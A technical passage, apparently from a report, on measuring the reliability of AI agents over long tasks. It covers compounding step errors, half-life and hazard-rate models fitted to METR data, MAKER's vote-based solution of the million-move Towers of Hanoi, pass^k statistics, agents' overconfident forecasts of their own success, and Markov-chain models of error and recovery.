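In the simplest step-by-step model, a run has n steps, the agent has to get all of them right, and it fails each one with the same probability e whatever happened before. Every factor in the chain rule is then 1 − e, so

P(run succeeds) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

An agent that fails 1% of its steps completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. The table gives this probability for other error rates and task lengths.

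| Step error rate | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

When e is small, the result depends almost entirely on n × e, the expected number of errors in a run, so a task ten times as long needs a tenth of the error rate for the same result. This is a good reason to measure steps. An improvement in single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial, but it raises the chance of completing a 1,000-step task from about 1 in 23,000 to better than 1 in 3.

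The same sensitivity means that small errors in the per-step rate can greatly change the whole-task estimate. If the true error rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, the agent completes the 100-step task 61% of the time, and if it is 2%, only 13% of the time. A per-step estimate within a factor of two would be excellent by the standards of HRA, but here it leaves the tester unsure whether the agent usually succeeds or usually fails.

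Multiplying step accuracies also assumes that errors are independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) uses the product only as a reference point. Its agents work out the tax on a transaction in five subtasks: classifying it, then finding the jurisdiction, the rate, any exemption, and whether the buyer has to account for the tax. A wrong classification can make the other four answers wrong. If each subtask is right 95% of the time, the product is 77%, but the agents could get anywhere from 75% to 95% of cases right, depending on how often errors occur in the same case. Mistakes in handing work from one agent to another could lower the figure further if the step accuracies don't include them.

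### Ord's constant-hazard model

The compounding formula needs a number of steps, which for most agents varies from run to run. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids counting steps by measuring a task's length as the time a person would need for it. He assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent's chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given no failure so far, is the same at every point. The success rate then falls exponentially:

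P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

Unlike the HEP-averaging formulas, this model gives the same answer however a task is divided. For the agent with a one-hour half-life, a ten-minute piece has a success probability of 0.5^(1/6), or 89%, and six such pieces in a row all succeed 50% of the time, the same as one 60-minute task.

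The model also gives the task length at which an agent succeeds with any probability p. This length is h × ln p / ln 0.5, where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For 80% success the length is 0.32 of the half-life, for 90% about one-seventh, and for 99% about one-seventieth.

Ord's evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR's suite had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and Ord considers the difference small enough to be noise. Across the models, he finds that his curve, which has one adjustable number, fits roughly as well as METR's, which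 has two.

He calls the result only suggestive, because it rests on one suite of tasks and he did not run a formal statistical comparison. He also warns that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the combined success rate falls more slowly than an exponential even when the hazard rate is constant within each task. METR's data on people show this slower decline. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard rate their success rate would be about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. They may have been better at correcting their mistakes, as defenders of holistic estimates would expect, or the data may simply mix people of different ability.

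The model is attractive mainly because it can extrapolate to longer tasks, but the estimate depends on the type of curve used. METR's type of curve, drawn through the same two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives a success rate of about 9% on a task of ten half-lives, or nearly ten hours, while the exponential gives 0.1%. The two curves are hard to tell apart near the half-life, where most of the informative data are, but they differ by a factor of about 90 at ten half-lives, a length a forecaster might care about.

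### A million steps without an error

Step-by-step estimates also show a developer what to fix. If the VAT agents fail 1% of the time on four subtasks and 10% on the fifth, they get 86% of cases right, and most of the improvement has to come from the fifth. Testing can also take less work, because a tester can try single steps without running the whole task.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, designed a system around both advantages. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier experiments by other researchers, models that wrote out the whole solution mostly succeeded with up to five or six disks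 and almost always failed with more.

Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, makes separate calls to a language model for each move. The input contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. For every move, the system collects answers until one of them leads every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

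P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising the per-step success probability to the power of the number of steps gives the probability of finishing without an error. If the model gets 99% of moves right, its chance of completing the puzzle is practically zero with a single vote per move, 34% with a required lead of three votes, and 99% with a lead of four. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

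Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on random samples of moves (ten thousand moves are about 1% of the puzzle). They used these estimates to predict what each model would cost for a 95% chance of success, and chose a small, inexpensive one, GPT-4.1 mini, with the winning answer required to lead by three votes. The system also discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words), since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000 for shorter answers but about 1 in 10 for those beyond roughly 700 tokens. In the full run, the system solved the puzzle without an error.

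Counting whole runs would have provided very little evidence of reliability, because one success in one attempt is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. The step-level results are better evidence that the system would succeed again, because the number of moves for which voting had not yet produced a winner fell exponentially with each further round, as the theory predicted.

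### What known, uniform steps leave untested

The puzzle suits the formula unusually well because its steps are all of the same kind and their number is fixed. The strategy also determines every move, so Meyerson and colleagues could check any sampled answer against the correct one. They deliberately supplied the strategy to test whether models can carry out a plan, leaving aside whether they can think of one. An agent that fixes a bug, by contrast, has to decide what the steps are, and nobody has a list of correct steps to measure its error rate against.

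The design also removes much of the dependence between steps that an ordinary agent would have. Each call starts from a complete description of the position, so an agent's confused reasoning at move 500 is not in the input at move 501. Most agents, by contrast, keep their earlier text in the input. The experiment therefore shows that developers can sometimes make steps nearly independent, but not that steps are independent in systems built differently.

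Even here, some moves were much harder than others. In an early test, the model attempted the same 10,000 moves twice and never got the same one wrong both times. But when Meyerson and colleagues included the long and badly formatted answers in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if every move were equally hard. Discarding those answers removed some of these double errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers they print for that move, the model treated the first disk in a list as the top of the stack, when it was the bottom, and so made an illegal move.

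Voting overcame that misreading because the correct answer was still the most common. If the misreading had been slightly more common, extra votes would have made the error more certain. *DIANOIA* (2026), a study of cooperating agents, notes more generally that majority voting loses its advantage as errors become highly correlated. The repeated checks in the Ispra benchmark had the same problem, and looked like strong protection only to analysts who treated them as independent.

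Sampling steps may miss one that the model reliably gets wrong. A random sample of 10,000 moves has less than a 1% chance of including any particular move out of a million, so the average error rate could be very low even if one such move was certain to make the task fail. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest rewording the question between votes. They have also begun to test a version in which the agents decide how to divide a problem. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones, but multiplication too has definite right answers at every stage.

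### Counting complete runs

A whole-run estimate requires no list of steps. The tester runs the agent n times, scores only the final outcome, and counts c successes. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p, c has a binomial distribution. The estimate of p is c/n, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), calculated with c/n in place of p. Eighty successes in 100 runs give an estimate of 80% with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

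That formula breaks down when every run succeeds, because the standard error comes out as zero. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, caution that such a result doesn't establish a success probability of exactly one. A more useful figure is the highest failure rate f at which n clean runs would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

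f = 3/n.

After 100 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such runs, so testers looking for rare failures may prefer to start agents from prepared states partway through a task.

The runs also have to be comparable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual formulas are valid only when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. If the first run books the last seat on a flight, the second faces a different task. The same study recommends recording the model version, the prompts, tools and memory, the budget, and the rules for recovery and for calling in a person. A failure rate applies to this whole setup, and changing any part of it may change the rate.

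### Succeeding every time

A customer-service agent may have to handle the same kind of request every day, so its operator wants to know whether it will succeed repeatedly. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k for this purpose. It is the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. For a task with c successes in n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the successful ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all of them:

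pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, this is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power would give 33%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this second method is biased upwards because it amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so the same successful run can be counted more than once. A similarly named measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.

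The order of averaging matters as well. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another, and users bring the first task three times as often. The average success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Squaring that suggests that the agent would succeed twice running 12.25% of the time. The correct calculation squares each task's own rate first:

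pass^2 = 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.19.

The agent is more consistent than its average suggests because most of its successes are on the easier task, where it is likely to succeed again. For the same reason, a second attempt helps less than the average suggests. If every attempt had a 35% chance of success, at least one of two would succeed 58% of the time, but the actual rate is 51%. Ignoring differences in difficulty between tasks, or heterogeneity, therefore has the same effect as ignoring dependence in HRA. It makes the estimate too pessimistic when every attempt must succeed and too optimistic when only one needs to.

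*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves in general that when runs share a hidden condition, pass^k is at least the average success rate to the power k. A large gap between the two is a reason not to treat runs as independent draws with one success rate. Published results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, have large gaps. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tested whether agents could reproduce the computations in published research, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) quotes figures for τ-bench's retail tasks.

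| | k | Average success on one run | Average to the power k | Success on all k runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-task example | 2 | 35% | 12% | 19% |
| Hardest version of *CORE-Bench* | 3 | 22% | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| Retail tasks, from *Beyond pass@1* | 8 | 61% | 1.9% | 25% |

More recent models also usually either succeed on every attempt at a task or fail on every attempt. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded on all three attempts at 31% of one group of 48 tasks and on at least one attempt at 54%, so its result varied between attempts on only 23%. On each task in another group, GPT-6 Astra either always succeeded or always failed.

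Heterogeneity also limits how much a tester learns from repeating the same tasks. Suppose the tester runs each of M tasks N times in order to estimate how the agent would do on similar tasks in general. The variance of the average success rate is

τ²/M + q/(MN),

where τ² is the variance of the success probability between tasks and q is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. More runs reduce only the second term. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a standard error of 7.3 percentage points, whereas treating the 400 runs as 400 different tasks gave 2.5.

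An average success rate can also hide declines on individual tasks. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of a model before and after further training, the average success rate on 104 banking-support tasks rose from 48% to 62%, but the observed rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those declines were probably due to chance, since the comparison used a limited number of runs, but a bank would still want to know which tasks were affected.

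### Why defenders count whole runs

The best argument for whole-run estimates is that they include recovery automatically. If an agent opens the wrong file but later finds the right one and completes the task, the run counts as a success. The evaluator doesn't need to add a recovery branch or estimate how often the agent notices its mistakes. A step model that counted opening the wrong file as failing a required step would score the same run as a failure.

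For language-model agents, it is often unclear what counts as a failed step. Hathidara (2026) argues in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that long tasks have many valid solution paths, so several actions may be right at any point and only the final outcome gives a clear label. An agent that reads an irrelevant file wastes a step but may do no other harm. By contrast, steps can be judged against the written procedure in THERP and against the strategy in the Towers of Hanoi.

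Whole-run estimates also account for errors that share a cause. If an agent misunderstands the request and therefore goes wrong at ten steps, the tester counts one failed run and doesn't have to choose a level of dependence between the errors. But the count covers only the conditions tested. An agent tested only with a working search tool may do much worse when the tool is down, just as the crews in the earlier example did worse with a faulty level meter.

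Finally, a whole-run count includes errors that nobody thought to list. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) analyses 1,642 records of several agents working together, labelled for 14 kinds of failure. Misalignment between agents, such as one agent misdirecting another, appeared in 53% of them. A tester who listed each agent's own subtasks and measured them separately could miss these errors entirely. A run with this label did not necessarily fail, so 53% is not a failure rate. But problems this common could easily make the product of step accuracies too high an estimate of whole-run success.

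The same analysis shows how much a step error rate can depend on counting the steps correctly. For the MetaGPT framework, the first program used to count handoffs between agents gave a typical value of one per run, but the correct value was four. Misalignment occurred in 63% of the MetaGPT runs, a figure that does not depend on the handoff count. With one handoff per run, this implies an error rate of 63% per handoff. With four, it implies 22% if handoffs fail independently.

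Whole-run estimates also have drawbacks. A tester who has only seen two-hour tasks has no whole-run estimate for a two-day task, and a failure count doesn't identify the step to fix. The count also depends on the scoring. If the final check misses a defect, the run counts as a success however many steps went wrong.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

A measured success rate and an expert's overall judgement are both holistic estimates, but they rest on very different evidence. Testers of agents can use either. One inexpensive way to get a judgement is to ask a language model how likely an agent is to succeed.

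Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared such forecasts with results on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. Three models attempted the tasks, and a separate agent running the same model forecast each outcome. The forecasting agent could read the program's files but not run code. Before the attempt, it saw only the task and the existing program. Afterwards, it also saw the proposed solution, and in one version it was told to look for bugs before answering.

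| Model | Measured success | Average forecast before | Average forecast after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

With 100 tasks, the measured success rates have standard errors of 4 to 5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gaps of 34 to 55 points between them and the forecasts made afterwards. Looking for bugs only narrowed the gaps. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the search lowered the forecasts by about the same amount whether the solution was right or wrong, and rescaling the original forecasts would have corrected them better.

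Overconfident forecasts can still be useful if they are higher for tasks that succeed than for those that fail. Kaddour and colleagues measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, where 50% is no better than guessing. Forecasts made beforehand scored between 53% and 64%, and those made after seeing the solution scored between 51% and 58%. The differences are not statistically significant, but seeing the solution doesn't seem to have helped much. One reason may be that a plausible-looking solution raises the model's forecast even when the solution is wrong.

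Forecasts during the attempt were no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% three-quarters of the way through, below its actual success rate. But forecasts fell more in runs that succeeded (46 points on average) than in runs that failed (38 points). Forecasts can therefore average close to the measured success rate while barely distinguishing one task from another.

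For these models, a crude whole-run estimate that gave every task the model's measured success rate would have scored better than any of the forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The measured rate would score 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5, while the best forecasts scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 respectively. The comparison slightly favours the measured rate, which comes from the same 100 tasks, but the gap is large enough that a rate from other, similar tasks would probably score better too.

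Consulting several models didn't solve the problem. In 87% of cases, the three models made the same prediction before the attempt about whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. HRA methods that require an expert panel to reach a consensus face the same risk, because the experts' agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if they share a bias.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that every model they tested was overconfident. They asked ten models for a new forecast after each action on 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident during a run, whereas the forecasts in Kaddour and colleagues' study usually fell. The studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also questioned the agent doing the work, while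 Kaddour and colleagues questioned a separate agent reading its record. Overconfidence therefore looks fairly general, but its trend during a run seems to vary.

Training can improve the forecasts. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that a simple statistical model using features of the whole run gave better estimates on eight benchmarks. Hathidara instead trained a small agent to forecast its own success in a simulated household. The average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate at that level of confidence fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12. The agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

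Running each task repeatedly would show which ones the agent tends to fail, but the trained agent can give a forecast at its first step, before those runs. It learned to do this in training, where it attempted each task six times and received feedback from the results on how far off its forecasts had been. SLIM's judges likewise needed tasks with known HEPs to calibrate their estimates. Agent developers can get such reference values by running the tasks, but HRA analysts usually could not.

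## Do an agent's steps fail independently and at a constant rate?

Raising the step success rate to the power of the number of steps gives the correct task success rate if every step of every task has the same chance of success, whatever happened earlier in the run. But some tasks are harder than others, and this alone makes the estimate too low.

In a hypothetical example, every task has 100 steps, and the agent must get all of them right. It gets each step right with probability 0.999 on the easy half of the tasks and 0.97 on the hard half. It completes 90% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones, or 48% overall. Estimating completion from the average step success rate of 0.9845 gives only 0.9845¹⁰⁰, or 21%. With 1,000 steps per task, the agent would complete 18% of tasks, while the same calculation would give about 1 in 6 million.

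The error always has this direction, as it does when a tester estimates pass^k from an average success rate. If the step success rate s varies between tasks of n steps, then

average of sⁿ ≥ (average of s)ⁿ,

because sⁿ, drawn as a curve against s, bends upwards, so high values of s add more to the average than low values take away. For two steps, the difference between the two sides is exactly the variance of s, which can't be negative.

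Pooling steps from real runs also underestimates the success rate, but by less. If each run stops at its first mistake, the agent takes about 95 steps on an easy task but only 32 on a hard one, so hard tasks contribute fewer steps to the count. This lowers the estimated error rate from 1.55% to 0.83% per step and raises the predicted success rate to 44%, still below the true 48%.

Differences between the steps of a single task have the opposite effect. If nine steps never fail and a tenth fails half the time, multiplying the average step success rate of 95% over ten steps gives 60%, but the agent completes the task only 50% of the time. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a test of agents that control a robot, provides evidence of such weak points. For the three strongest agents, 56% of pairs of failures on the same test occurred at the same stage, against 31% expected by chance.

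### Does the hazard rate fall during a task?

An agent might also become more or less reliable as a run goes on. The half-life model that Ord proposed in 2025, with its constant hazard rate, assumes that it doesn't. In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ),

where h is again the half-life. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. A k below 1 means that the hazard rate falls during the task, and a k above 1 means that it rises.

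Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant hazard rate. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone didn't persuade him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

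The table shows how much k matters away from the half-life.

| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 (typical agent) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the half-life | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The half-life | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten half-lives | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

With k at 0.6, agents do better on long tasks than Ord's first model predicted and worse on short ones. However, the log-logistic curve, the type METR uses, fitted slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent completes 99% of the time, and Ord concludes that this length is deeply uncertain.

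### How easy and hard tasks can imitate a falling hazard rate

Hamilton and Ord inferred what happens during a task by comparing short tasks with long ones. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, so the apparent fall in the failure rate could come from differences between tasks, as Ord warned in 2025.

Suppose that, at every task length, half the tasks are hard and half are easy. The agent's hazard rate is constant within each kind, with a half-life of 15 minutes on hard tasks and four hours on easy ones. The last column shows the hazard rate an analyst would infer from the overall success rate.

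| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Overall success | Apparent chance of failing in the next minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.4% |
| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% | 1.7% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 84% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 4 hours | almost 0% | 50% | 25% | 0.3% |

The apparent hazard rate falls to an eighth of its starting value, although the hazard rate on each task does not fall as the agent works. By four hours the agent has failed almost all the hard tasks, so nearly all its successes are on easy ones.

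How developers should use agents depends on which explanation is right. If the hazard rate falls within each run, an agent that has worked for three hours is more reliable than a fresh one, and dividing a long job among fresh agents loses that advantage. If the fall comes only from mixing easy and hard tasks, an agent that has lasted three hours is probably working on an easy task, and a fresh agent that took over from the same correct state would do as well.

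Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no success-versus-length curve of METR's type can rule out a rising hazard rate within tasks. METR's curve is

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets its steepness. Zhao assumes that the hazard rate changes in the same way in every task but is higher in some tasks than in others. Under that assumption, a suitable mixture of difficulties can produce this curve from any within-task k equal to or greater than β. If β is 0.8, for example, k could be 0.8 (falling), 1 (constant) or 2 (rising), and even a perfectly measured curve would not show which. Only a β above 1 narrows the possibilities to a rising hazard rate.

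β is at most 1 if the agent's 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon. The horizons given earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 and 59 minutes, have almost exactly that ratio.

Zhao also simulated tasks that all had constant hazard rates but differed in difficulty. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53, close to the values Hamilton found for real agents. One could therefore expect Hamilton's result even if METR's tasks also had constant hazard rates and differed in difficulty, though the simulation doesn't show that they do.

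The preprint's sole author reports using AI assistants to do much of the mathematics and write the code, then checking the proofs and results. Readers can easily check the proof about the curve, which follows in a few lines from older results on mixtures, but they have to take more of the data analysis on trust.

### What a second run reveals

Running each task more than once provides the missing information. If the hazard rate is constant within a task, an agent is as likely to get through one hour twice as to get through two hours once. This holds for each task, so it also holds for any mixture of tasks. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 36% of the time, the same rate as one run of a two-hour task. If all one-hour tasks were equally difficult, both runs would succeed only 20% of the time (0.45²).

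Now suppose that the hazard rate falls during a task. Two one-hour runs go through the dangerous opening twice, while a two-hour run goes through it once, so the pair of short runs is less likely to succeed. With a rising hazard rate, the pair is more likely to succeed, because neither run reaches the dangerous later part. Zhao's general result is that two runs of a task of length t both succeed as often as one run of a task of length

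2^(1/k) × t.

An analyst can therefore estimate 1/k from the distance between the curve for one success and the curve for two. An estimate above 1 indicates a falling hazard rate, and an estimate below 1 indicates a rising one.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied METR's repeated runs of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, a model's runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and task length alone determined the success rate. So either tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, or something else makes runs of the same task agree. The difference doesn't show whether the hazard rate changes.

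Zhao used this agreement to estimate 1/k for models in two METR releases, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. No model in either release had a 95% interval entirely above 1, so the repeated runs provide no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. The rate could still be falling, because many of the intervals are wide and include values on both sides of 1.

For the strongest models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes), the evidence somewhat favours a rising hazard rate. For GPT-5 in the older release, the estimate of 1/k is 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54). At that estimate, two runs of a one-hour task would both succeed about as often as one run of a 74-minute task. If the hazard rate were constant, the equivalent single task would be 120 minutes long.

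Runs that start together might have the same outcome because they share a faulty server, which would make the hazard rate appear to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, with start times at least an hour apart. The table shows how many of the strongest models with enough data had intervals entirely below 1.

| Runs and tasks compared | Older release | Newer release |
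|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed people doing | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks whose human time is an estimate | not available | 0 of 6 |

In the newer release, the result disappears when the tasks are split into those whose human times METR measured and those whose times it estimated. Smaller samples give wider intervals, which may account for part of this. But the median of 1/k across all eligible models also moves closer to 1, from 0.66 for all tasks to 0.78 for tasks with measured times and 0.98 for those with estimated times. This comparison is rough because the three groups don't include the same models. Zhao suggests that the cause could be either the mix of tasks or errors in the human times, but can't tell which.

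The releases are not independent tests either, because they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría (2026), who found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which a single run does. A constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter. The smaller measured drop is consistent with a rising hazard rate, but it comes from the same METR data.

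### The assumptions behind the rising hazard rate

Zhao's conclusion depends on several conditions that METR's data can't confirm:

- Runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is taken as given. The batch comparison needs this only for runs in different batches.
- Long tasks have the same spread of difficulty, minute for minute, as short ones, and the hazard rate follows the same pattern in every task.
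- METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun and which runs to exclude do not favour particular outcomes or levels of difficulty in a way that distorts the curves.
- The mix of task types doesn't change with length in a way that distorts the comparison.
- The overall success rate follows METR's log-logistic curve.
- A one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one.

Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to doubt the log-logistic curve. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI models and found that it hardly rises as the time a human needs goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steeply. Their more flexible curves predicted held-out results better than METR's type of curve on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement was for weaker models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the choice of curve may matter less for the models in Zhao's table. When Zhao left out all tasks shorter than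 eight minutes, the results for the strongest models changed little.

The last condition determines what a rising hazard rate would mean. If a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a four-hour task, a k above 1 means that the agent becomes more likely to fail as it works, perhaps because errors accumulate. If not, the same k may only mean that longer tasks are harder in other ways. For example, writing a whole program may require design decisions that never come up in writing any of its functions.

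According to Zhao, Pranay Mahendrakar argued in the preprint *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026) that the rival accounts describe different levels of the same data. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, for instance, the hazard rate is constant within each task and falls across the collection, so both descriptions are correct. Mahendrakar adds that the choice of account hardly affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast of high reliability. This fits the twentyfold disagreement about 99% horizons. The argument doesn't settle what happens within a task, which an operator needs to know when deciding whether to leave an agent running.

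### Experiments that score every step

METR's analysts have only the outcome of each run. With artificial tasks, researchers can check every step and see directly whether the error rate changes.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If a model were right on 99% of turns throughout, its chance of having made no mistakes would not drop below 50% until turn 69.

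To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's record of its own earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the record contained no errors, so the length of the input mattered. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy from length alone but still did worse after errors. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

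This is strong evidence against independence for models that answer without reasoning, because the experimenters inserted the errors themselves and differences in difficulty can't explain the result. It is weaker evidence against a constant hazard rate, because if the first error ends the task, the agent never works from a record that contains its own errors. A constant rate might then be nearly right for the largest models over 100 turns. In most agents' work, though, a run can continue after a mistake, and one mistake can lead to another.

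More realistic tasks provide similar evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in repeated runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, an agent that had just departed from the standard sequence of calls was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it on the next call. That comparison holds the model and the task fixed. In SWE-agent, GPT-4's edits to program files eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. In THERP's dependence equation, this would correspond to a weight of about 0.37, between moderate and high dependence. Some of this apparent dependence probably reflects the difficulty of the task, because a file that is hard to edit on one attempt is likely to be hard to edit on the next.

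A single error rate can also hide very different trends. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, keep a ledger for 400 steps without reasoning before its answers. At every step, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers, and say whether it had already seen the record's code. Serval scored these parts separately in 20 runs.

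The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in processing the current record stayed at about 0.4% per step, although the data don't rule out a doubling in the second half. But the hazard rate for errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% after that, and a second machine gave almost the same figures. If the early rate had continued, about 47% of runs would have finished without a recognition error, but only one of the 20 did.

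The work had become harder. Codes that repeated after 150 or 300 steps could appear only late in the ledger, and the model often missed them. For codes that repeated after 5 or 40 steps, it missed no more in the second half than in the first. It also reported new codes as repeats once in the first half and 39 times in the second, when there were more earlier codes to confuse them with. A rising hazard rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent's general ability declines during a run.

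Serval also tested the counter with irrelevant text before each record, and it went wrong in all 20 runs. In a separate test, Serval added 10 to one counter value in the model's record. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When every later message included the true count, the model returned to it within two steps. So the same component can make no errors in undisturbed runs, carry an earlier error forward without correcting it, and recover almost immediately when given an outside check. The experiment used one small model on trivial steps, so its figures are weak evidence of the error rates of stronger agents.

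### Steps that depend on the agent's current state

A Markov chain can represent dependence and recovery without a separate probability for every possible history. The analyst assigns each moment of a run to one of a few states and estimates how often the agent moves from each state to every other. The run ends when it reaches success or failure. The chance of each move depends only on the current state and stays the same throughout the run.

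*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a small version with three probabilities: that an error enters, that the agent recovers from it, and that the error leads to failure. Suppose an agent that is on track makes an error on 2% of steps. While the error remains, each step has a 30% chance of recovery and a 20% chance of ending in failure. The agent starts on track, so it can't fail on the first step. The hazard rate is 0.4% on the second step and settles at about 0.8%, even though the three probabilities stay constant. A tester who could see an error was present would put the next step's risk at 20%.

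In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le develop a method for fitting such chains to records of runs. A program groups similar steps into states and counts the moves between them. It then checks that knowing the previous state as well as the current one does not improve the predictions, and that the chain correctly predicts how long successful runs take. If either check fails, they recommend dividing the records into groups before counting.

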